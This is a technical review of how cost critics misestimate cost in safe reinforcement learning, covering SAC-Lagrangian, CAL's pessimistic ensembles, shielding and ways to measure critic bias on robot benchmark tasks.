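OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has SAC-Lag code that instead updates the multiplier from the logged cost of episodes, after a warm-up period. Its TD3 and DDPG versions do the same (DDPG is the older off-policy algorithm on which TD3 builds). In *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained drones to hover. They waited until an episode was complete, then updated the multiplier from its discounted measured cost.

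| Implementation | What the multiplier follows |
|---|---|
| WCSAC | The critic's estimate |
| *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* | The critic's estimate |
| CAL, by Wu and colleagues | A pessimistic estimate from several critics |
| OmniSafe's SAC-Lag | Measured episode cost |
| Safe SLAC, by Hogewind and colleagues | Measured cost of each training episode |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Average measured cost in the latest epoch |
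| Qi and colleagues | Discounted measured cost of a whole episode |

Two papers that report results for "SAC-Lag" may therefore have tested algorithms with different exposure to critic error. If a version that updates the multiplier λ from measured costs violates the constraint, a constant offset in the critic cannot be the cause, at least once λ has had time to adjust. The cause may be critic errors that differ between actions, or the delay in λ, which changes only after the costs have occurred.

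### The lower of two critics

SAC's protection against overestimated reward, taking the lower of two critics, has the wrong sign for costs.

Suppose two critics have independent errors, X and Y, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The larger error equals (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2. The first term averages zero and the second averages 1/√π, so the larger error averages about +0.56 and the smaller about −0.56. Taking the lower reward estimate therefore offsets some of the overestimation that selection causes. For costs, selection causes underestimation, and taking the lower estimate adds to it, so the counterpart of the reward technique is to take the higher cost estimate.

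Bootstrapping accumulates this bias, as it does the selection bias. With γ = 0.99 and an error standard deviation of only 0.01, the accumulated bias reaches about −0.56, or more than 5 units of cost per episode on the benchmark scale. Two critics trained on the same data usually make similar errors, which reduces the bias.

The mistake is easy to make when adapting code written for rewards. If costs are stored as negative rewards, taking the minimum is correct, because the lower of two negative values is the higher cost. If costs are positive, the same code selects the lower cost. OmniSafe's SAC-Lag avoids this mistake, but its policy objective uses only one cost critic, so costs lack the protection that rewards get from taking the lower of two critics. Hogewind and colleagues do not specify whether their unsuccessful attempt with TD3's techniques used the lower or the higher of two cost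 estimates.

At least one method deliberately uses the lower of two cost estimates. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes agents trained on two Atari games with a "shield" that can override their actions. Before each move, a learned model of the game simulates 512 possible continuations. Two cost critics estimate the costs beyond the end of each simulation, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate. It also uses the lower estimate in the critics' training targets. If fewer than 99% of the continuations look safe, a cautious backup policy takes over. Goodall and Belardinelli chose the minimum to prevent overestimated costs, which would trigger the backup policy too often.

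Taking the minimum of the cost critics' estimates is more defensible here than in SAC-Lagrangian. The agent's main policy trains only on reward, so its training does not favor actions whose costs the critics underestimate. Some selection for these actions remains because the shield lets through actions with low cost estimates. But since the main policy isn't optimized against the critics, the main bias in their targets may come from taking the minimum.

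The shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579 in *Assault* and from 15,697 to 4,889 in *Seaquest*. The best score rose in *Assault* and fell in *Seaquest*. Each result comes from a single run. Goodall and Belardinelli did not test the shield with one critic or with the higher of the two critics' estimates, so the results support shielding in general but don't show whether taking the minimum helped.

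### The case for guarding against overestimated cost

An agent that overestimates cost may avoid useful actions and never collect the data that would correct the error. Hogewind and colleagues make a similar criticism of LAMBDA, an earlier image-based method that trains on the worst predicted cost across several simulated worlds. Its policies used less of their cost allowance than they could have. A critic that raises every estimate may also stop distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones.

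In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) worry mainly about overestimation. Their method builds on PPO and multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on C, the cost so far in the episode plus the critic's estimate of future cost. With a limit of 25, the weight is very nearly 1 − 3^(C − 25). It is 0.89 when C is 23, zero when C is 25 and −8 when C is 27. If the true total is 23, an estimate 4 too high turns a useful reward into a heavy penalty, while an estimate 4 too low barely changes the weight. This makes overestimation unusually harmful to reward learning in their method.

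As precautions, they add a penalty on the square of the critic's output, cap its estimate at the cost limit, and start training with a limit of 50, which falls to 25 over the first 50 epochs. The looser initial limit gives the agent time to explore and keeps an inaccurate early critic from penalising rewards too heavily.

The penalty on the critic's output has a large effect despite its weight of only 0.1. For a fixed target y, the estimate that minimises (Q − y)² + 0.1Q² is y/1.1, about 9% too low. Bootstrapping compounds the reduction. If the agent incurs a steady cost c at every step and γ is 0.99, the true cost value is 100c, but the penalised estimate satisfies Q = (c + 0.99Q)/1.1, which gives only about 9c. A neural network's estimates will not match this calculation exactly, but the penalty produces a large underestimate by design.

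Even so, the agents' average costs were close to the limit on six navigation tasks, probably because the method counts costs already incurred in the episode. If the critic misses a future cost, that cost still enters C when it occurs, and the reward weight falls. SAC-Lagrangian's policy update has no such correction, so the result does not justify using the same penalty there.

Zhang and Guo also removed the penalty and the looser early limit, one at a time, on two tasks. Removing the penalty reduced the reward for much of training and made costs more variable on both tasks, although the reward eventually recovered. Keeping the limit at 25 from the start slowed early learning on the easier task and substantially reduced the reward on the harder one. Both precautions therefore helped the agent learn, but the tests did not measure the critic's error. The penalty may have helped by stabilising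 the critic rather than by removing overestimates.

Qi and colleagues also list reducing overestimation as a goal, but they mean overestimated reward. They use an ordinary cost critic, so their paper is not evidence that overestimated cost is the greater danger.

### One critic for reward and cost together

A designer can avoid the cost critic, the limit and the multiplier by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a cost occurs. Markowitz and colleagues call the result a "mixed-sign" reward. The threshold argument no longer applies here, which leaves open whether errors still affect reward and cost differently.

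Markowitz and colleagues compared SAC and TD3 with their own algorithm, which uses one value critic and gentler policy updates. They tested 24 combinations of robot, task, obstacles and penalty, with five training runs each. SAC and TD3 generally collected reward well only when the penalty was close to zero. With larger penalties, they tended to give cost more weight than the new algorithm did, and earned less in total. They did well only in the runs where their early balance between reducing cost and gaining reward was similar to the new algorithm's.

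The SAC and TD3 critics underestimated the combined value, compared with measured returns, in every task with the two simpler robots. For the four-legged robot, the direction of the error varied. A combined value may be too low because the reward estimate is too low, the cost estimate is too high, or both, and a single critic cannot separate these errors. Here the agents were too cautious, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found in SAC-Lagrangian.

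Markowitz and colleagues attribute this to the critics' tendency to overfit early experience. If an agent learns to avoid obstacles before it learns to reach goals, it may go on neglecting the goals. Taking the minimum over two critics may also contribute. When the minimum is applied to reward minus cost, it selects the lower estimate of the total, which can reflect lower predicted reward, higher predicted cost or both. Markowitz and colleagues changed both the number of critics and the policy update in their new algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum.

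Experiments with reward alone show that taking the minimum of two critics can overcorrect for overestimation. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank SAC's policy network to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights while keeping the critics at full size. Performance fell, the policies became less varied, and the critics' average values on a common dataset were lower than with a full-sized policy. These lower values do not prove underestimation, because a worse policy also has a lower true value. But replacing the minimum with the mean or maximum recovered much of the lost performance, and on one task the small policy sometimes beat the standard version.

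They attribute the problem to poor data, because the agent explores too little when its value estimates are too low. Their tasks had no costs, but using the higher of two cost critics' estimates could create the same problem in constrained learning by keeping the agent away from actions that are actually within the limit.

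## Measurements of cost-critic error during training

Researchers measure a cost critic's bias by comparing its estimates with the average discounted cost of test episodes. A negative bias means that the critic underestimates cost. Researchers looked for underestimation this way in three studies and found it in all three, along with violations of the cost limit.

| Study | Algorithms | Tasks | Source of the true cost value | Training runs | When cost was underestimated |
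|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | SAC-Lag | Hopper and a button-pressing task | 100 test episodes | Not stated for this test | During training, on both tasks |
| Gao and colleagues | CPO and PID-Lagrangian | Several environments | 1,000 episodes | 6 | Consistently during training |
| Li and colleagues | Five off-policy methods with cautious cost estimates | Five navigation tasks | Recorded test episodes, number not stated | 10 | Early in training |

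### The size of the error in SAC-Lagrangian

Only Wu and colleagues measured the bias of plain SAC-Lag. They tracked it for about 200,000 steps on the button-pressing task and 150,000 on the hopper, and describe the underestimation as severe. They plot the errors without giving numerical values, so the axes give only a rough idea of their size. The axis is marked from −10 to 0 for the button task and from −40 to 40 for the hopper.

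The critic predicts discounted cost. With γ = 0.99 and 400 steps per episode, an error of −5 on the button task would correspond to about 20 units of cost per episode. On the hopper, the cost is the robot's speed, and a steady speed v has a discounted sum of about 100v. An error of −20 would therefore mean that the critic underestimates the speed by 0.2 at every step, compared with Safety-Gymnasium's speed threshold of 0.74 for the hopper.

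### Underestimation in on-policy methods

Gao and colleagues, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured cost-critic bias in two on-policy methods. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) takes small policy steps predicted to satisfy the cost limit. PID-Lagrangian adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and its rate of change. The critics in both methods consistently underestimated cost, but the paper does not give the size of the error as a number.

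Old data cannot easily explain this, because on-policy critics train only on the current policy's episodes. In the algorithm that Gao and colleagues describe, the critic estimates the value of a state rather than of a state and an action. It learns from the costs that followed in the collected episodes, without searching for the action with the lowest estimate. Their two arguments for the bias therefore don't describe these critics exactly, because one relies on a minimum over actions and the other on a policy that follows the slope of an action-value critic.

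A weaker form of selection is still possible. Some actions in a batch appear low-cost because the episodes that followed them happened to incur few costs. The policy update makes those actions more likely, so the existing critic underestimates the new policy's cost. Refitting the critic on the next batch should remove much of this error, because the random variation in that batch is different. A bias that persists for much of a ten-million-step training run probably has another cause as well.

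### Early errors in the navigation tasks

Li and colleagues tested a point robot on reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box, and a car-like robot on two button-pressing tasks. Their discount factor of 0.975 and cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode give a discounted limit of almost exactly 1. An error of −0.5 would therefore amount to half the permitted cost.

All five methods included some protection against underestimating cost, but their critics still underestimated it early in training. Costs exceeded the limit at the same stage, both while the agents collected data and in separate tests. The bias of Li and colleagues' own method, COX-Q, later converged to zero, while the other methods became too cautious or remained unstable.

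Li and colleagues attribute the bias to sparse cost signals and call it, rather than exploration, the major bottleneck on these tasks. They compared COX-Q with two variants, one without its exploration strategy and one with a strategy that does not limit the cost incurred while collecting data. The choice of strategy clearly affected training costs in the locomotion tasks but had little effect in navigation. In navigation, the direction that improved reward also rarely conflicted with the direction that reduced cost. The two conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases over the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on the pushing task.

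This shows that switching between these exploration strategies did not help much, but it does not show that an accurate critic would have prevented the violations. COX-Q's limit on exploration relies on the cost critic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not control cost effectively when the critic's estimates are unreliable, as they often are early in training. The agents also started above the cost limit, where COX-Q takes smaller exploratory steps, so it behaved much like the variants. An exploration strategy that did not depend on the critic might have given a different result.

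### Selected errors or too few costs

Two explanations for the bias are possible. The first is the selection effect, from which Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both start. In the second, the critic has seen too few costs, or learns too slowly to keep up with a changing policy, and would underestimate cost even if the policy ignored its output. The explanations make different predictions:

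| Test | If the policy selects errors | If the critic has seen too few costs or lags |
|---|---|---|
| Compare actions in the same state | The policy's own actions are the most underestimated | Equally unfamiliar actions are similarly underestimated |
| Set the multiplier λ to zero | The selection bias disappears | The bias remains |
| Provide a cost signal at every step | Some bias remains | Bias from missing costs shrinks, but lag may remain |
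| Train a second critic that the policy never uses | The second critic is less biased | Both critics are similarly biased |
| Let the policy become safer | Costs can still be underestimated | A lagging critic tends to overestimate cost |

The hopper result suggests that sparse costs do not fully explain the underestimation. The critic receives a cost signal at almost every step there, and SAC-Lag still underestimated the total cost. A delay in the critic's learning could still explain this result, because a hopper incurs more cost as it learns to run faster. A critic slightly behind the current policy would estimate the cost of a slower robot.

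Wu and colleagues also tested a pessimistic estimate, which adds a margin based on disagreement among several critics. The estimate was too high early in training on the hopper, as intended, but not on the button task, and they attribute the difference to sparse costs. If the critics' errors had merely been independent, the margin should have offset some of the bias. But critics trained on data with almost no costs can all produce similar estimates that are too low, which keeps the margin small.

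*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in a walking task. The robot received a signal of 1 while upright, and because it rarely fell, the signal was nearly constant. This reduced the spread of the critics' estimates enough to make the paper's method unstable. To avoid this, the researchers combined the signal with the robot's forward speed.

Lag alone does not explain the early navigation results well. The agents began above their cost limit and became safer, so a critic that only lagged behind the policy should have overestimated costs, because its estimates would still have reflected the earlier, higher ones. The underestimation is easier to explain if the critic's estimates started near zero and training had not yet corrected them.

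Wu and colleagues found that more updates per action did not improve compliance with the limit, which is evidence against simple undertraining. The result is consistent with both main explanations, because extra updates do not add the missing cost events and they give the policy more chances to exploit errors.

The two causes can also work together. Suppose that entering a certain area has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 1, and the agent has entered it 50 times. There is a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, probability that the agent has seen no cost there, in which case a critic that averages the observed costs would estimate a cost of zero. Otherwise, its estimate would be at least 0.02, twice the true value. These errors average out to zero across many training runs, so rare costs alone do not make this simple critic biased.

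Suppose the agent can choose between two such areas. The probability that at least one looks free of cost is about 0.84, and an agent trained to reduce cost will choose that one. Rare costs produce many estimates that are slightly too low and a few that are far too high, and the policy avoids the areas with high estimates. In this example, the bias occurs only when data are sparse and the agent selects areas by their estimated cost.

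### Comparing the policy's actions with stored ones

The most direct test would sample states from the replay buffer and compare the critic's error on the action stored with each state to its error on the action the current policy prefers there. For each action, a researcher would reset the simulator to that state, take the action and then follow the current policy to the end of the episode. Averaging the cost over many runs would estimate the action's true cost value. If selection is an important source of error, the critic should underestimate the cost of the preferred action more than that of the stored action.

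None of the three studies made this comparison. They measured the critic's overall error, which can be negative under either explanation.

Even this test would need a control, because the training data often cover the policy's preferred action less well than the stored one, and that alone could make the critic's error larger. The researcher could add a third action, chosen at random but as far from the stored action as the preferred one is. If selection contributes to the error, the critic should underestimate the cost of the preferred action by more than that of the random one. The two errors should be similar if missing data is the main cause.

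Running the test at several values of λ would provide another check. In the earlier model of selection, the cost error is zero when λ is zero and grows as λ rises, whereas missing costs should affect the critic even when λ is zero. Changing λ for long enough would also change which states the agent visits, so the researcher would have to change it only briefly or compare the actions in a fixed set of states.

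### Matching the estimate to the true value

Measuring the critic's error requires comparing estimated and actual costs over the same period, and the length of an episode makes this difficult. In Wu and colleagues' pseudocode, the critic's target always includes the estimated cost of the next state, even at the last step. A critic trained this way estimates costs beyond the time limit, while a test episode stops there.

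This hardly matters at the start of an episode. With γ = 0.99, a steady cost and 400 steps, the episode contains 98% of the discounted cost of continuing forever. With 50 steps left, the remaining steps contain only about 40% of the discounted cost of continuing forever from that point. Averaged over all the steps, the proportion is about 76%, so a perfectly accurate critic would appear to overestimate by about a third. With Li and colleagues' discount factor of 0.975, the apparent overestimate would be about 11%. This effect would hide underestimation, so it cannot explain why the studies found it.

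Wu and colleagues do not specify which states they used to evaluate the critic. The average cost of test episodes estimates the true cost value only at the states where episodes begin, so evaluating the critic on other states could distort the measured error in either direction. Suppose the true cost value of the current policy averages 2 at the start of an episode but only 1 in the replay buffer, because older policies spent more time far from hazards. An accurate critic averaged over the buffer would seem to underestimate by 1. If the buffer instead contained more states near hazards, an accurate critic would seem to overestimate.

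Liu and colleagues encountered this problem in SGPC, which corrects its cost estimates during training. It subtracts the average discounted cost of recent episodes from the critic's average estimate over a batch from the buffer. They warn that the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time, so the result is not an unbiased estimate of the critic's error. Li and colleagues' measurement is less prone to this problem because they computed the bias from the critic's outputs and recorded test trajectories.

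The precision of these measurements also depends on the number of test episodes. On the easier button task, Liu and colleagues' SAC-Lag agents had an average cost of 26.9, with a standard deviation of 46.7 across test episodes. An average of 100 such episodes has a standard error of about 4.7, and an average of 1,000 has one of about 1.5. Random variation could hide a small bias in a single measurement or make one appear where there is none, but it cannot explain an error that is negative throughout training.

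### Errors that an average conceals

A cost critic can have zero average error and still badly underestimate cost near hazards. Suppose 90% of states are far from any hazard and have a true cost value of 0.5, while the other 10% are close to one and have a true value of 6. If the critic estimates 0.8 in the first group and 3.3 in the second, the small overestimates cancel the large underestimates, so its average error is zero. But it underestimates cost by 45% in the states where the agent most needs an accurate estimate.

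Conversely, a small average underestimate may come mostly from states where every available action is safe and so have little effect on behaviour. Plotting the error separately for states near hazards would distinguish the two cases, but the three studies plot only the overall difference during training.

Averaging over training runs can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag five times on the half-cheetah with a cost limit of 25. In their tests, the average cost was 195.3 and the standard deviation was 389.3. One policy with a cost of about 974 and four with costs near 1 would produce almost exactly those figures. The average reward and its standard deviation also fit a pattern of one very fast robot and four slow ones. An average critic error over these runs might not describe any of them.

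Some studies instead measure the Bellman residual, the difference between a critic's estimate and its training target. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports residuals on trajectories unlike those in training, with the largest prediction error on the half-cheetah task. Residuals can be computed without running complete test episodes from every state, but a small residual does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

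The average residual is especially easy to misread when costs are sparse. If 1% of steps have a cost of 1, a critic that estimates zero cost everywhere has a residual of zero on the other 99% of steps and an average residual of only 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the true cost value is about 1, so the critic's error is about 100 times its average residual.

### Bias that coincides with violations

In all three studies, underestimated costs and violations occurred together. Part of this association is automatic, because both are calculated from the true cost. Suppose a critic always estimates a cost of 2, the limit is 2.5, and the true cost varies between 1 and 3 for reasons unrelated to the critic. Whenever the agent breaks the limit, the critic is also underestimating the cost. Underestimation and violations would rise and fall together even if the policy never used the critic.

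In SAC-Lag there is a clear route from the bias to violations, at least when the critic also controls the multiplier. The route is less clear in the on-policy methods. Gao and colleagues write CPO's constraint as

J_C(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d,

where J_C(π_k) is the current policy's expected discounted cost and A_C(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a instead of following that policy. CPO estimates A_C from c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s), where V_C is the critic's estimate for a state.

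If V_C is too low by the same amount δ in every state, the estimate of A_C rises by (1 − γ)δ and the second term of the constraint rises by δ. This makes the constraint stricter if J_C comes from measured episodes. If J_C comes from the critic, it falls by δ and the two changes cancel. A uniform underestimate therefore does not loosen the limit in either case. The bias can cause violations in CPO only if it differs between states, for example by being worse near hazards, and the overall measurements do not show whether it did.

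Changing the critic's estimates gives better evidence that bias causes violations than observing whether the two occur together. In one such test, Gao and colleagues replaced the added costs in their method, MICE, with fixed constants. The agent violated constraints more often with a constant of 5 than with 3, so raising the estimate more did not reliably make the agent safer.

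## Experiments with several cost critics and pessimistic estimates

If underestimated costs cause violations, raising the estimates should reduce them. The most common way to raise them is to train several cost critics, called an ensemble, and use a value above their average. Where the critics disagree, some of them must be wrong. The algorithm therefore treats disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce, and adds a larger margin where the critics disagree more. The usual formula is

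Q_c^UCB(s, a) = mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation.

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", and k sets how cautious the estimate is. Some methods use the highest estimate instead.

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and four critics estimate an action's cost at 6, 8, 10 and 12. Their mean is 9. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.

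| Rule | Estimate | Compared with the limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 6 | Within |
| Mean | 9 | Within |
| Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | 10.1 | Over |
| Maximum | 12 | Over |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 13.5 | Over |

If the true cost is 11, only the last three rules move the multiplier λ in the right direction. If it is 9, those three rules make the agent give up reward without making it safer.

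The maximum has no k to tune, but it tends to rise with the number of critics. With E critics, it can exceed the mean by at most √(E − 1) standard deviations. For four critics that limit is 1.73, so the mean plus two standard deviations (k = 2) is never below the maximum.

### CAL

Later work most often builds on CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), by Wu and colleagues. CAL makes two changes to SAC-Lagrangian, and the first is the pessimistic estimate. It trains four cost critics for locomotion tasks and six for navigation tasks, and uses Q_c^UCB in place of the single critic's estimate in both the policy update and the multiplier update. It sets k to 0.5 on every task except box-pushing, where k is 0.8.

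Each critic is trained toward a target that uses only its own estimate for the next state, so the margin does not enter the targets and cannot accumulate through bootstrapping.

The second change is the augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation technique that adds a squared penalty to the objective:

−(c/2)(E[Q_c^UCB] − d)².

Here c is a positive constant, unrelated to the cost function. In the policy update, the penalty has the effect of replacing λ with an effective multiplier:

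λ̃ = max{0, λ − c(d − E[Q_c^UCB])}.

With λ = 3, c = 10 and a limit of 10, an average estimate of 10.5 gives an effective multiplier of 3 + 5 = 8. An estimate of 9.8 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and 9.5 gives zero. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian would use a weight of 3 in all three cases and adjust it slowly afterwards. The effective multiplier therefore changes immediately with the current gap between the estimate and the limit, while λ builds up from past gaps.

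### How steadier learning shrinks the margin

A pessimistic estimate rules out some safe policies, which can reduce reward. Wu and colleagues argue that the augmented Lagrangian gradually reverses this loss. The squared penalty keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit, so the agent collects most of its data near one good policy. With more data there, the critics' estimates become more accurate and their standard deviation falls. This shrinks the margin and lets the agent use more of its cost allowance.

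Their proof covers only the first part of this argument. They define an "energy" that is large when the policy and λ are changing quickly:

‖rate of change of π‖² + ½(rate of change of λ)².

If c is large enough, this energy always decreases near a locally optimal policy that just meets the limit. The proof assumes continuous time and treats the cost estimate as a fixed function of the policy, so it leaves out the changes in the critics that the rest of the argument depends on.

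The remaining evidence comes from six training runs each on the hopper and the harder button-pressing task. The critics' standard deviation fell towards zero, and the gap between the pessimistic estimate and the measured cost narrowed. Measuring the true cost was essential because a falling standard deviation alone would show only that the critics' estimates had converged. Training costs also became steadier and moved closer to the limit. CAL violated the limit less than a version with a much larger k but no augmented Lagrangian.

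### Benchmark results

Wu and colleagues compared CAL with three off-policy methods on navigation and locomotion tasks, again with six runs each. SAC-PIDLag is a version of SAC-Lagrangian whose multiplier reacts faster, WCSAC guards against the worst outcomes, and CVPO replaces the usual alternating updates with an expectation-maximisation procedure. CAL clearly outperformed all three on every task when data was limited.

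The experiments also included five on-policy methods trained for five million steps. CAL reached about the same reward as the best of these on each task with far fewer samples and violations, except that IPO earned more on several navigation tasks. None of the on-policy methods met the cost limit on every task.

The off-policy comparison was uneven because CAL usually made 20 updates per action, while the other methods mostly used their lower default settings. But more updates did not make the other methods comply better in the two-task test described earlier, so the extra updates probably do not explain CAL's better safety. CAL also needed some tuning, with c set to 10 on most tasks, 100 on the ant, and 1,000 on the half-cheetah and humanoid.

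Making 20 updates per action does not suit every setting. When Li and colleagues ran CAL with sparse costs of 0 or 1, this many updates quickly made it too cautious, so they used one. They point out that the locomotion tasks in the original experiments had a denser signal because the cost was the robot's speed. But CAL had also done well with 20 updates on button-pressing tasks, where costs are sparse, so sparsity may not fully explain the problem.

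Wu and colleagues then varied three settings separately:

| Setting | At zero or a low value | At a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| k, the weight on disagreement | At 0, many more violations | Lower cost, but less reward if k is too large |
| c, the strength of the squared penalty | At 0, severe swings that hurt both reward and safety | Steadier learning, but slower gains in reward |
| E, the number of cost critics | Slightly higher cost | Generally lower cost, most clearly on a hard car-robot task |

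With k = 0, the agent never settled on a policy within the cost limit on two tasks, PointButton2 (the harder button-pressing task with a point robot) and CarButton1 (the easier one with a car-like robot). That version still used the augmented Lagrangian and averaged six critics, so the two together were not enough to make the agent safe on those tasks.

### Correcting a bias or adding caution

Raising the estimate reduced violations, but it would also do so if the critic were accurate. In the multiplier update, adding a margin to the mean is equivalent to lowering the limit d by that margin, and any method that aims below its limit should violate it less.

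The failures at k = 0 are more informative, because an agent that settles above the limit must be using a cost estimate that is too low. With an accurate estimate of the policy's cost, the multiplier would have kept rising. The critics may have underestimated cost, or their average over states in the replay buffer may have differed from the current policy's cost. Wu and colleagues measured underestimation in SAC-Lag on PointButton2, which supports the first explanation there, but they did not measure it on CarButton1.

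A useful control would set k to zero and lower the limit by the average margin that CAL had used. If this agent were as safe as CAL and earned as much reward, the critics' disagreement would have added no benefit beyond that of a stricter limit. Wu and colleagues did not run this comparison.

Pessimistic estimates can distinguish between actions that a lower cost limit would treat alike. Suppose two actions both have a mean estimate of 9, but the critics' standard deviation is 0.5 for one and 3 for the other. With k = 0.5, their pessimistic estimates are 9.25 and 10.5, so the policy update favours the action on which the critics agree more closely. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on whether the critics are more accurate where they agree.

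### The maximum of four cost critics

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests the other common rule, which takes the maximum of the critics' estimates. Its system trains four cost critics and uses this maximum to steer a trained policy away from actions whose future cost would exceed the remaining allowance.

The researchers checked whether the critics' estimates were consistent from one step to the next. An estimate passes if it is at least as high as the current step's cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state, using the candidate action with the lowest estimate in that state. If it is lower, the difference is the shortfall. They ran the check once with the mean of the four critics' estimates and once with the maximum.

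| Task | Steps that pass: mean | Steps that pass: maximum | Average shortfall: mean | Average shortfall: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with hidden hazards | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Car-like robot | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.09 | 0.72 |

The maximum did better on three tasks and worse on two. The improvement was large for the car-like robot and small for the ant. For the point robot, the pass rate fell slightly, but the average shortfall grew almost fivefold.

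The maximum can do worse than the mean because it raises the estimates on both sides of the check. Suppose two critics both estimate a cost of 7 from the current state but estimate 4 and 8 from the next state, and the current step costs 1. Ignoring discounting, the check passes with the mean, since 7 = 1 + 6, but fails with the maximum, since 7 < 1 + 8. The maximum therefore does not guarantee an upper bound on cost, as noted in the paper.

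Passing the check also doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. When costs are sparse, a critic that always estimates zero does well on the check, as it does on the average Bellman residual.

### Errors that all the critics share

CAL's critics have the same architecture, learn from the same data and differ only in their initial weights, so they may make the same mistake. If an action's true cost is 12 and the four estimates are 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1, their standard deviation is only 0.07. With k = 2, the pessimistic estimate is about 6.1, and k would have to be about 85 for it to reach 12.

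The same limit applies to the maximum. *RE-SAC* (2026), a paper on controlling bus fleets, splits the error of the lowest of several reward estimates into two parts. The equivalent for the highest of several cost estimates is

error of the maximum = error of the mean + (maximum − mean).

The term in brackets depends only on how far apart the critics' estimates are. An error that shifts all the estimates equally shifts their mean by the same amount and doesn't change the correction.

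*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) notes that averaging n models divides their mean squared error by n if their errors are uncorrelated, but does not reduce it if the errors are perfectly correlated.

The earlier model of selection shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost from five actions with equal true costs, and each critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single critic underestimates the chosen action's cost by 1.16 on average. The table gives the approximate average error with four critics, for different correlations between their errors on the same action. These figures are illustrative, not published results.

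| Correlation between critics | Mean | Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | Mean + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

With independent critics, averaging alone removes half of the bias, and k = 0.5 removes most of the rest. At a correlation of 0.9, the same settings remove very little. CAL's failures at k = 0 are more consistent with highly correlated critics, because averaging six independent critics should have removed more than half of the selection bias. But independent critics could also have failed this way if the remaining bias accumulated through bootstrapping.

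When costs are rare, critics are more likely to share errors, because they may all learn from the same cost-free visits to a dangerous area and predict zero cost there. Training each critic on a different random sample of the replay buffer would not help, because no sample can contain a cost the agent has never incurred.

Later methods have kept much of this design. *Don't Trade Off Safety*, which learns from a fixed dataset, uses the same formula to decide whether a policy is within its limit. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains critics with the same architecture and data that differ only in their initial weights. It uses their disagreement to lower the cost estimate during exploration, so it too would not correct an underestimate that all the critics share.

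### Separate targets

Critics that start with different weights can still disagree usefully if training preserves that disagreement. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) studied this in *Why So Pessimistic?* for rewards in offline learning, where pessimism means lowering the estimate. They compared two designs. In one, each critic learns from its own target, and the algorithm applies pessimism only afterwards, as in CAL. In the other, all the critics learn from a single pessimistic target.

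They analysed very wide neural networks, whose training follows a simple formula. Let e be the error that a critic's random initial weights leave in its estimates for the next states. Let B be a matrix that describes how bootstrapping spreads these errors from one state to another. The amount subtracted from the average estimate is then approximately

- separate targets: √(E[(Be)²])
- shared target: B√(E[e²])

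where the average is over critics. The first expression can never be negative. The second can, because B may contain negative numbers: training a network to lower its estimate in one state can raise its estimate in another.

For example, suppose errors from two states are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the relevant row of B is (1, −1.5). Separate targets give a penalty of √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8. The shared target gives a penalty of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and subtracting this negative penalty raises the reward estimate. With costs, the same reversal would lower an estimate that the penalty is supposed to raise. In 1,000 simulations with randomly generated data and linear critics, 221 had this reversal for at least one state and action.

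The difference between shared and separate targets was also large in practice. On tasks where a four-legged robot had to learn to cross a maze from recorded data, methods with shared pessimistic targets failed completely with either 4 or 64 critics. With separate targets, the score on one large maze was 46.8 with 4 critics and 72.6 with 64. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6. Using more critics made no noticeable difference on simpler locomotion tasks. Wu and colleagues similarly found that ensemble size mattered most on a harder task.

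This supports CAL's choice to keep the margin out of the targets. The Q-barrier system instead uses the higher estimate from two randomly drawn critics in its targets. Its diagnostics do not test whether this contributed to the larger shortfalls on two of the tasks.

Separate targets do not make up for missing data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when a dataset covered only a narrow range of behaviour, such as recordings of an expert, their method could need an extra penalty on actions outside the dataset. They argue that this is because the ensemble cannot predict the value of poor actions without any examples of them.

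### Making critics disagree where data is missing

Training critics on different data, the simplest way to make them more diverse, may not be enough. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an ensemble in which each critic learned from a separate part of the dataset. The critics still differed very little, so their disagreement understated the uncertainty.

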